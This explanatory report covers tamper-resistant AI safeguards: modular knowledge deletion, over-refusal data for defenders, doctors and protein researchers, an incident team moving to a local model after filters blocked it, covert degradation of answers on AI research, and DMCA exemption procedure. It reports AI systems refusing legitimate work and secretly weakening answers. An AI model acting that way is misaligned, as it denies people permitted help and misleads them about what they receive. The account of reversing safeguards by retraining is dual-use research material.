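2. Add a small group of extra neurons, or calculating units, to every layer of the model for each subject. The groups for one subject make up its module.
3. When the training text is about virology, let the model use both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Always adjust the module afterwards, but adjust the general weights only some of the time.
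4. When the text is general, adjust the general weights. Occasionally switch on a random module too, so that the model works well with or without it.
5. After training, keep each module or delete it, depending on who will use the model.

With four modules, the output of each modified layer is a simple sum:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

Here h is the input to the layer, E₁ is the layer's general part, and E₂ to E₅ are its pieces of the four modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, so a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

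Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its prediction error on each subject falls. They then find how far into that run the ordinary model had reached the same error as the model they are testing:

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach that error ÷ steps in its full run

A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts the subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training. The ratio doesn't measure the share of knowledge left. Models learn fastest early in training, so one with a ratio of 0.5 may be much more than half as good. Even a model that has never seen a subject scores well above zero, because general skill with language helps it predict any text.

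### From children's stories to virology

The smallest experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and about 2 million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. In one test story, a boy hears a whirring noise, and the model had him find an alien when the alien module was on and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The table gives average compute ratios. The last column gives the ratios after the researchers retrained each model on a small sample of the removed topics, as an attacker would.

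| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, with a separate model for each version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA add-ons on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning a finished model (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched filtering throughout, while retraining almost completely reversed the unlearning. The LoRA models were worst at the removed topics, but also at general stories.

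Step 3 of the method involves a trade-off, because the more the general weights learn from a special topic, the better the model handles that topic, but the more it still knows after someone deletes the topic's module. When the general weights never learned from the special topics, GRAM's ratio was 0.88 on topics it kept and 0.69 on topics it removed. When they always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the main virology experiment they learned from about half of it.

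That experiment used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized code. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with none of these four subjects and four with one each. GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering on the subjects they kept and the ones they removed, but filtering took five full training runs and so five times the computing. Unlearning again failed once the researchers retrained the model on the removed subjects. They retrained it on only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, to represent an attacker with limited means. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing would partly recover the removed subjects even from filtered models.

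LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison, so GRAM needs some other advantage to justify its added complexity. With all four subjects switched on at once, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. LoRA got worse on every subject in the same test. This difference would matter to a laboratory that needed both virology and cybersecurity.

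GRAM also did better with badly labelled data. The researchers tested this on 400-million-parameter models by removing the labels from half the training data. The filtered and LoRA models treated the unlabelled half as general text, so they still learned the dangerous subjects and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled text and scored 0.60 on them after the researchers deleted the modules, though its score on general text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). This is probably because labelled virology papers make the virology module specialise in virology, and similar unlabelled papers then mostly change that module too. This could help a lot in practice, because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document, and Roland and colleagues list such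 errors as an open question.

The last experiment covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, except that the largest GRAM model did unusually well on the subject it kept, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they trained it. Measured by compute ratio, the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew, and retraining recovered less of what had been removed. That is encouraging, but bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, so a very large model might be worryingly good at virology even without its module.

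Nobody has yet shown that GRAM works in a finished assistant. The models in these experiments only continue text. Developers normally train a model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that would strengthen the separation or erode it. They measured how well the models predict text but did not test practical tasks such as planning an experiment. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

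### A module as a file or as a service

A virology module contains what both a vaccine team and an attacker need, so the developer still has to decide who qualifies for it and how to deliver it.

A developer could publish the general model and send the module to an approved laboratory as a file. The laboratory could run everything on its own machines, keep its data private and fine-tune the model however it liked. But the file would work equally well for anyone else who got a copy. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has about 49 million parameters, or roughly 100 megabytes. Anyone can download the rest of the model, so a thief or a careless employee would only have to copy that one file, and the developer couldn't get it back. Rosati and colleagues mention cryptographic designs that prevent unauthorized changes to a model's weights. Such a design might control who can make changes,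 but an authorized user who ended up with an ordinary working copy could still pass it on.

Alternatively, the company can run the model itself and switch the module on for approved customers. The laboratory then has no file to leak, and the company can switch the module off again. But, as is usual with closed models, the laboratory has to send in its data and can fine-tune only as far as the company allows. A safety researcher who needs to examine or alter the model's internal workings couldn't do so through an ordinary customer account.

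The laboratory could also download the general model and teach it virology itself, but it would have to do the same retraining as an attacker. The virology papers in the GRAM experiments came from Europe PMC, a public repository of biomedical research, so both could start with the same material. Deletion is a serious barrier only if the module holds knowledge that is harder to find than these papers.

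## What counts as legitimate adaptation, and what locks cost those who need it

A developer that withholds a virology module, or trains refusals into a model, needs a rule for deciding who may get past the lock. Legitimate adaptation serves a lawful and beneficial purpose, but nobody can observe a benefit in advance, so the rule has to use something easier to check, such as the user's identity, the stated purpose, the capability sought or the precautions taken. Each of these tests would turn away some users who deserve access or admit some who don't.

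Most of the published evidence on how locks hinder legitimate users comes from hosted models. Very little concerns locks in the weights, probably because strong ones are rare. The two kinds of lock can call for different remedies, since a user blocked by a company's filter may only need a less restricted service, while a user who has to change the model itself needs fine-tuning.

### Four tests of legitimacy

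Under an *identity* test, the developer checks who the user is, perhaps by asking for an employer, a professional licence or a company registration. The developer can do this once, before the user sends any requests, and forging credentials takes more effort than inventing an explanation. But the check doesn't cover what the user does with the model, so a hospital employee could pass it and still misuse the model. A skilled amateur, meanwhile, may have no institution to vouch for them.

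A *purpose* test matches the definition of legitimate adaptation most closely, but it is also the easiest to cheat, because the user only has to type a sentence. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, download them, and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other, although only the introductory text differed.

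Honestly explaining a request can also make a model more likely to refuse it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied requests from students defending computer systems in an official competition. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the student's authorization or role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so most of the difference probably came from the statements rather than the tasks. The paper suggests that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them. Written permission from a system's owner would be better evidence of purpose than a typed claim, because someone other than the user has confirmed it.

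Linder and colleagues prefer to judge a request by the *capability* it would give the user. They rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. A model that scans a private program for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack. One that writes code to exploit those weaknesses contributes much more, and one that finds vulnerable machines online and attacks them carries out most of the attack. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company drew a similar line in a later release by letting users have the model look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them.

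Ratings like these apply to one request at a time, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces. Retraining is even harder to assess because the modified model will answer every later request, so a capability test for adaptation would have to cover everything that model could do.

A *precautions* test assesses how the user will contain the modified model, for example by keeping it on an isolated machine, limiting who can use it and deleting it after the project. Someone without an employer could pass this test. But precautions mainly prevent accidents and theft. They are weak evidence of intent, because a poisoner also has good reasons to keep a model secret. Outsiders would also find them hard to verify.

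### Four hard cases

The table applies the tests to four users who might want to get past a lock. The last is a real case. In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

| User | Identity | Stated purpose | Capability sought | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
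| Unaffiliated security researcher | Nobody to vouch for them | Plausible but hard to prove | Moderate for finding flaws, higher for exploiting them | Can test on their own machines and report flaws privately |
| Hospital virologist | Easy to confirm | Hospital can confirm it | May overlap with weapons work | Depend on the hospital's computer security |
| Safety researcher who trains a model to misbehave | Easy to confirm only at a known institution | Sounds harmful out of context | Depends on the misbehaviour | Can keep the model isolated and unpublished |
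| Perplexity | An ordinary company with no special credentials | Publicly stated | Political information | Few needed |

An identity test would reject the security researcher even if they were better at finding flaws than many company employees. It is fairer to judge the capability they request and the precautions they take. Looking for flaws in a program on one's own computer is a modest request, and a record of reporting flaws privately before publishing them is some evidence of good faith. The case is harder when the researcher needs a working exploit to convince a company that the flaw is real. A hosted model that answered the researcher's questions would usually be enough, without fine-tuning.

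The virologist's case is nearly the opposite. A hospital can easily confirm their identity and their work, but the knowledge they want may be among the most dangerous in a model. If access depended only on a capability test, they would be refused along with everyone else. Any decision to give them access has to be based on who they are and how their hospital would protect the model.

A safety researcher's training data might look just like an attacker's. To test whether a monitoring system can detect a deceptive model, a researcher may first have to train a model to deceive. A small model that lies about its test scores is of little use to a criminal, but a model retrained to help with weapons would be dangerous if it leaked. Precautions therefore matter more for more dangerous capabilities, and publishing the modified weights would remove most of the protection they provide.

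R1 1776 shows that developers and governments can lock behaviour that isn't dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) cites research by Pan and Xu, who found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than models from elsewhere. A user who only wanted answers to such questions could have switched models, but Perplexity wanted R1 itself without the political refusals, so it needed to retrain the weights. It also published the result for anyone to download. That would be reckless with a virology model, but it does little harm when the restored ability is discussing Chinese politics.

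A technical lock that preserved every refusal would have preserved the political ones too. Whether the change was lawful also depends on the country, so the law alone can't settle whether it was legitimate. The capability test handles this case best. Perplexity's change gave nobody a dangerous ability, so there was no need to vet the company. That suggests applying the capability test first, and checking identity, confirmed purpose and precautions only when a change would give the user something dangerous.

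### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

In July 2026 an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions by itself, broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

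Hugging Face's team first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With it, the team reconstructed the attack in hours, work that usually takes days. Using a local model also kept the stolen credentials recorded in the log within the company.

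The lock that failed here was on a hosted service. Hugging Face doesn't mention fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the ordinary released version apparently did the work without refusing. A hosted service that recognised the team as incident responders could also have done the analysis, but the company would have had to send it sensitive data. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to check it before an incident.

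People drew very different policy conclusions from the episode. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face was more cautious in its post, writing, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." The company didn't know at the time whether the attacker had used an unrestricted open-weight model or jailbroken a hosted one, so it couldn't tell whether filters had slowed the attacker at all.

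Hugging Face, which gave the account, also has an interest in the outcome because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission." The post doesn't name the providers or give the number of blocked requests. The account is good evidence that a filter can lock out real defenders during an emergency, but it can't show how often this happens.

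### How often models refuse defenders

The competition that Campbell and colleagues studied gives a better idea of how often models refuse legitimate requests. Student teams defended working computer systems against professional attackers, and the researchers collected 2,390 of the students' requests to AI models, all with legitimate purposes. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

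The models most often refused to help with some of the most important tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those for help analysing malicious software. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload," compared with 11.2% of requests without them. When a request contained such a word and also mentioned authorization, the refusal rate reached 50%.

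The models refused no requests for log analysis, the task that Hugging Face's providers blocked. This is probably because the students' logs were more ordinary, while Hugging Face's log was full of working attack code. The name of a task therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a filter will interfere with it.

All three models date from 2024, and companies have since changed their filters. Anthropic reports that the filters on Fable 5.1 block 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than its earlier ones. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that approved security teams also get reduced safeguards. The students didn't need to fine-tune the models, which could already give the help they asked for. A person who gets a refusal can also rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders, which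 may be unable to rephrase and could leave a system exposed.

### Refusals of medical questions

Most hosted models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four of them with open-ended medical questions in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini refused less than 0.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's refusals were concentrated in Swahili and Zulu, so a low average can understate how often speakers of some languages are refused.

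Claude Fable 5 was an exception. Anthropic released it in June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, so they differ only by a service lock. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial refusals by Fable 5 on six of eight sets of medical questions. The model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 41.5% of questions about images of diseased tissue. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases in a test of diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms. Many of these cases involved inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious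 connection with weapons. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused none of the rare-disease cases.

Rewording the prompt didn't help much. When the researchers removed the sentence that described the model as assisting a specialist doctor, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. It answered the other 104 and ranked the correct disease first in 39.4% of them. The other models did so for 20.9% to 27.7% of the full set, but the 104 cases may have been unusually easy.

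A doctor using Anthropic's app would have lost less than these figures suggest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the app automatically passes a blocked request to a less capable model, Claude Opus, and tells the user. Okonkwo and colleagues used the programming interface, which blocks the request unless the customer has arranged for another model to take over. Opus 4.8 answered every rare-disease case in their test, so the doctor would have had a weaker assistant instead of none. A hospital whose software relied on the programming interface could have received no answer.

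Anthropic had expected many mistaken refusals. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay its release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic introduced a more precise filter, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own testing. Okonkwo and colleagues tested the earlier, unusually strict filter and asked each question only once.

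Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model after the August change, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. So the clinic's poisons specialist might still have had trouble with it, but a more precise filter or approved access would solve that without retraining.

### Refusals of laboratory questions

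Weidener and colleagues, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, measured refusals in protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set described the same task for three proteins: a harmless human one, one from a serious disease-causing organism, and one that was a toxin or came from an organism under special controls. In May 2026, they ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models. The models refused 20.0% of the prompts about harmless proteins overall, but the rate varied enormously between models. The table gives refusal rates for six of them, including rates on a separate set of 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse.

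| Model | Harmless protein | Toxin or controlled organism | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 refused openly harmful requests without refusing much harmless work, so the high refusal rates of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on harmless proteins were avoidable. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Claude's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. This brought no gain on the most dangerous proteins, because both versions refused all of those prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 was convenient for researchers only because it accepted almost every request, including ones it should have refused.

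The middle column is harder to interpret. Its prompts described legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. Refusing these requests hinders that research, but they are also the ones where a company has the most reason to check who is asking.

Refusals do more damage when a model is running a chain of tools by itself. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop the whole process, and they cite an earlier test of automated protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task. A laboratory in this position needs a different model or a service that will accept the work, rather than a way to fine-tune the model.

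### Biology models trained without viral data

Fine-tuning becomes necessary when the model never learned the subject, because a more permissive service can't supply knowledge that isn't in the weights. Maiwald and colleagues give two examples among specialised biology models. Evo 2, which works with genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data, which made it substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect such proteins.

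Public-health researchers have good reasons to want models that work well on viruses. *Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees* mentions CoVFit, a version of the protein model ESM-2 adapted to predict how well variants of the Covid-19 virus would spread. In *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes*, Sawhney, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) retrained protein models that handled viral proteins poorly and reported that this helped. Both projects needed weights that the researchers could change.

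Safeguards account for only some of the poor performance on viral proteins. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* found that ESM-2 did worse on viral proteins than on others, although its developers had not excluded viruses from its training data. A virologist whose model performs poorly therefore can't assume that a safety decision is the cause.

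Where developers did leave out viral data, the exclusion seems to hinder a determined researcher fairly little. Fine-tuning experiments by Maiwald and colleagues suggest this, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that data exclusion did not withstand fine-tuning in Evo 2. It hinders a virologist without the skills and computing power to retrain a model more.

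Some laboratories could avoid the problem by starting with a different model. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes LucaVirus, which was trained on viral genomes and proteins from the beginning. A hospital virologist who could use such a model would have no safeguard to remove, but the same question of who should have access would then apply to that model.

### Hidden limits on AI research

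When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's help with AI development, and at first didn't show users when it was doing so. According to the original system card, quoted by the software blogger Willison (2026), the limits applied to requests for help building leading language models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, changing the model's internal activity or applying a form of fine-tuning from the same family as LoRA. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

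Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Critics objected to both the limits and the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and called the policy "anti-science." Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while sabotaging others, which would increase the imbalance of power.

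Hidden limits can be worse for a researcher than refusals, because a researcher who is refused knows to look elsewhere but may build on a deliberately weakened answer. Suppose a safety researcher had tested how well Fable 5 could design training systems, to judge how fast AI might improve itself. The limits could have produced a falsely low score, and the researcher would have had no way of knowing.

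Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy within two days of the release, but kept the limits themselves. Since then, Fable 5 has visibly handed such requests to Opus, as it does for biology and cybersecurity, and the API has returned a reason for each refusal. In an explanation reproduced in a second post by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that after the change users might see more mistaken refusals while the company refined the filters.

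Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake but thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons, whether safety or business, not to help other companies build competing models. This disagreement concerns the capability test, since even a well-known researcher with an honest purpose may ask for help that Anthropic doesn't want to give. Researchers wanted the full abilities of a model that Anthropic was already running, which a less restricted service would have provided without fine-tuning.

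### Researchers who have to change the model

Some safety research can also be done through access that the developer provides. Anthropic's system card describes giving outside testers versions of a model without its training to avoid harmful behaviour. The testers can find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, without having to remove the refusals themselves. But the company chooses the testers and decides which versions they get.

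In other experiments, researchers study the retraining itself. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had to do the fine-tuning to measure how easily it reverses data filtering. Likewise, a researcher studying how deception develops during training has to train a model and examine it along the way. A hosted fine-tuning service might be enough for some of this work, if the company accepted the training data, but not for a study that requires access to the weights.

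These researchers therefore have the strongest need for modifiable open-weight models, and effective tamper resistance would obstruct them more than it would the defenders and doctors whom hosted filters have blocked. They can often reduce the risk by using a small model or a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, as several tamper-resistance studies did, but the results may not hold for the large models that people use.

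## How US anti-circumvention law grants exemptions

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which users may break them anyway to do something otherwise lawful. Film and music companies wanted the ban to stop piracy, but it also applies to the software in cars, voting machines and hospital scanners. The ban may not cover an AI model's safeguards, but its exemptions are a long-running public attempt to decide who may get past a lock, and on what terms.

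### Why a lawful use can require an unlawful act

Section 1201 bans circumventing any technological measure (a digital lock, such as encryption or a password check) that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A lock meets this test if people normally need a key, code or process authorised by the copyright owner to reach the work, so even a weak lock can count. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the lock, without the owner's permission.

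Suppose a computer scientist buys a second-hand voting machine to look for security flaws. The manufacturer owns the copyright in the machine's software and has put the software behind a password. Copying the software to study it is probably fair use, the doctrine that allows some unauthorised copying for purposes such as research and criticism. But fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and getting past the password is circumvention, which is a separate violation. A federal appeals court drew that distinction in 2001 in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about a program for decrypting DVDs.

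Courts have disagreed about whether circumvention must have some connection with infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a 2004 case about garage-door openers. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in 2010 in *MDY v. Blizzard*, which concerned a program that played a video game automatically. The scientist's legal risk therefore depends partly on which court hears the case. A copyright owner who wins can collect $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. Wilful circumvention for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offence.

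### The separate ban on tools

Section 1201 also forbids making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying tools and services for breaking locks. The ban covers a tool if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. It also covers tools for breaking locks that restrict copying, although the statute doesn't forbid breaking those locks.

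| | Lock on access, such as a password | Lock on copying, such as a block on saving a film |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking it yourself | Banned, but the three-yearly rules can exempt users | Not banned, though the copying itself may infringe |
| Supplying a tool or service to break it | Banned, and the three-yearly rules can't exempt anyone | Banned, and the three-yearly rules can't exempt anyone |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round of rulemaking, confirms that the statute gives no authority to lift the tool ban. An exemption could let the scientist bypass the voting machine's password, but it couldn't let a company sell the scientist a program that does it. A computer scientist can probably write that program, but most farmers and hospital technicians can't, and anyone they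 pay to break the lock may be supplying a banned service. Exemptions therefore most benefit people with enough skill to use them unaided.

### Three permanent exemptions

Congress wrote several exemptions into the statute itself, and these don't expire. Three of them concern software and research.

| Exemption | What it allows | Main conditions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering, section 1201(f) | Breaking a lock on part of a program to learn how to make another program work with it | A lawful right to use the program, no other purpose, information not already readily available, no infringement | Users may develop the necessary tools and share them for the same purpose |
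| Encryption research, section 1201(g) | Finding flaws in the encryption on copyrighted works | A lawfully obtained copy, an attempt to get permission first, no breach of other laws | Researchers may develop tools and give them to collaborators |
| Security testing, section 1201(j) | Finding and fixing security flaws in a computer, system or network | Permission from the computer's owner or operator, no breach of other laws | Testers may develop and distribute tools solely for such testing |

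For encryption research, the statute also directs courts to consider whether the person studies, works or has training in the field, and whether they told the copyright owner what they found. For security testing, courts consider whether the person used the results only to improve the owner's security or shared them with the developer. A researcher can't be sure in advance how a court would weigh these factors.

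Unlike the temporary exemptions, these permanent ones allow people to make tools, but none clearly covers the scientist with the voting machine. The interoperability exemption doesn't fit because the scientist isn't trying to make another program work with the machine, and the encryption research exemption may not fit because the flaw may have nothing to do with encryption. The security-testing exemption comes closest, since the scientist owns the machine, but it emphasizes the owner's own security, which fits awkwardly with a plan to publish the results for everyone's benefit. In 2015 the Copyright Office concluded that the permanent exemptions didn't cover the full range of legitimate security research, so researchers had to rely on a temporary one.

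### From petition to rule

The U.S. Copyright Office (2024), in the final rule from the last completed round, describes the three-yearly rulemaking as a "fail-safe" that Congress created to protect lawful uses, including fair use. A request for a new exemption goes through seven steps:

1. *Petition.* Anyone can file one. They describe in plain words which works and devices they want to get into, who would do it, for what purpose, and what stands in the way.
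2. *Grouping.* The Copyright Office combines similar petitions into classes and publishes a notice of the issues it wants people to address. At this stage it drops only petitions that fail the statute's basic requirements.
3. *Evidence.* Supporters file their complete legal and factual case, opponents answer it, and supporters reply. The replies can't introduce new evidence.
4. *Hearings.* The Office holds online public hearings on points that the written comments left unclear, and may send participants further questions.
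5. *Consultation.* The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency.
6. *Recommendation.* The Register publishes a recommendation, with reasons and proposed wording for each exemption.
7. *Rule.* The Librarian of Congress adopts a final rule, and its exemptions last three years.

The Librarian has the legal authority to decide on exemptions but largely follows the Register, and in 2024 accepted all of the Register's recommendations. NTIA has much less influence. That year the Register recommended against proposals on fan videos, online courses, AI research, and the preservation of software and video games, although NTIA had at least partly supported the petitioners on each one.

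### What petitioners have to prove

The Register recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works during the next three years. Petitioners therefore have to show that their proposed use probably doesn't infringe copyright and that section 1201 prevents it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the ban stays in place, and the copyright owner never has to show that the lock is necessary.

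The statute lists five factors for the Register and the Librarian to weigh:

- how available the works are for use
- how available they are for nonprofit archives, preservation and education
- how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research
- how circumvention would affect the market for the works or their value
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate

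Public safety isn't one of the listed factors. The last factor is broad enough to include it, but the Copyright Office generally leaves such matters to other regulators and points out that an exemption doesn't excuse anyone from other laws.

The evidence requirement can make an exemption much narrower than the one proposed. In the 2024 round, the advocacy group Public Knowledge and the repair company iFixit asked for an exemption to repair commercial and industrial equipment, offering four types as representative examples. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the Federal Trade Commission and NTIA all supported the request. The Register found enough evidence only for food-preparation equipment of the kind used in shops and restaurants, so the exemption covers only that equipment. Owners of other machines may have had the same difficulty, but nobody had documented it well enough.

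An exemption can also specify who may use it and how. The statute provides exemptions for classes of works, but the U.S. Copyright Office has long held that it can narrow a class by the use or the user to limit harm to copyright owners. Two exemptions, one for films and one for e-books and other electronic texts, let researchers at nonprofit universities break locks to analyse large collections by computer. In 2024 the Register recommended letting researchers at other nonprofit universities work with such a collection too, but only by logging in to the server of the university that holds it, without downloading a copy. A developer faces a similar choice between sending a laboratory a virology module as a file and letting the laboratory use it on the developer's own machines.

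### Expiry and renewal

Every temporary exemption ends after three years unless someone asks to renew it. In the early rounds, petitioners had to prove their case anew each time. Since the round that ended in 2018, the Copyright Office has renewed exemptions based on the earlier evidence unless someone seriously challenges it. The petitioner writes a paragraph or two on why the need continues and swears that, to their knowledge, nothing material has changed.

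An opponent can stop this shortcut only by offering evidence of a new development that makes the old record unreliable, such as a court ruling, a new technology or a change in the market. The U.S. Copyright Office calls this "meaningful opposition" and doesn't accept speculation or general disapproval. If the opponent succeeds, the exemption doesn't end immediately, but its supporters have to go through the full process again to keep it.

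Renewing an exemption can take little work. Michael Weinberg, who runs a centre for innovation law at New York University, has repeatedly sought renewal of one that lets owners of 3D printers bypass locks restricting which printing materials they can use. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked* (2026), he reports that nobody opposed the latest request and that the Office plans to grant it, though someone still had to file it.

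In the 2024 round, nobody petitioned to renew the exemption that let people with physical disabilities use alternative controllers to play video games. The Copyright Office had found strong reasons for the exemption in 2021 and had recommended that Congress make it permanent. Without a petition, the Register could not recommend renewal, so the exemption lapsed without opponents having to show that disabled players no longer needed it.

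### The security research exemption

The exemption for good-faith security research at first covered only specific products. In 2006 the Librarian exempted research on music CDs whose copy protection created security flaws, after Sony BMG sold discs that secretly installed risky software on customers' computers. An exemption for research on certain computer games followed in 2010 and lapsed in 2012. The Librarian granted a general exemption in 2015 and widened it in later rounds.

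| Round | Terms |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Covered consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and implantable medical devices not used for patients. Research had to take place in a controlled environment and break no other law. Except for voting machines, researchers had to wait a year before starting. |
| 2018 | Removed the list of devices. Also allowed research on a computer system with its owner's or operator's permission. The environment no longer had to be "controlled", though it still had to be designed to avoid harm. |
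| 2021 | Breaking another law no longer cost a researcher the exemption, though the researcher could still face liability under that law. |
| 2024 | Renewed without opposition. |

To qualify for the current security research exemption, a researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer system's owner or operator. The researcher may circumvent the protection only to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and must do so in an environment designed to avoid harming anyone. The researcher must use the results mainly to make that kind of device or its users safer, and must not handle them in a way that helps others infringe copyright.

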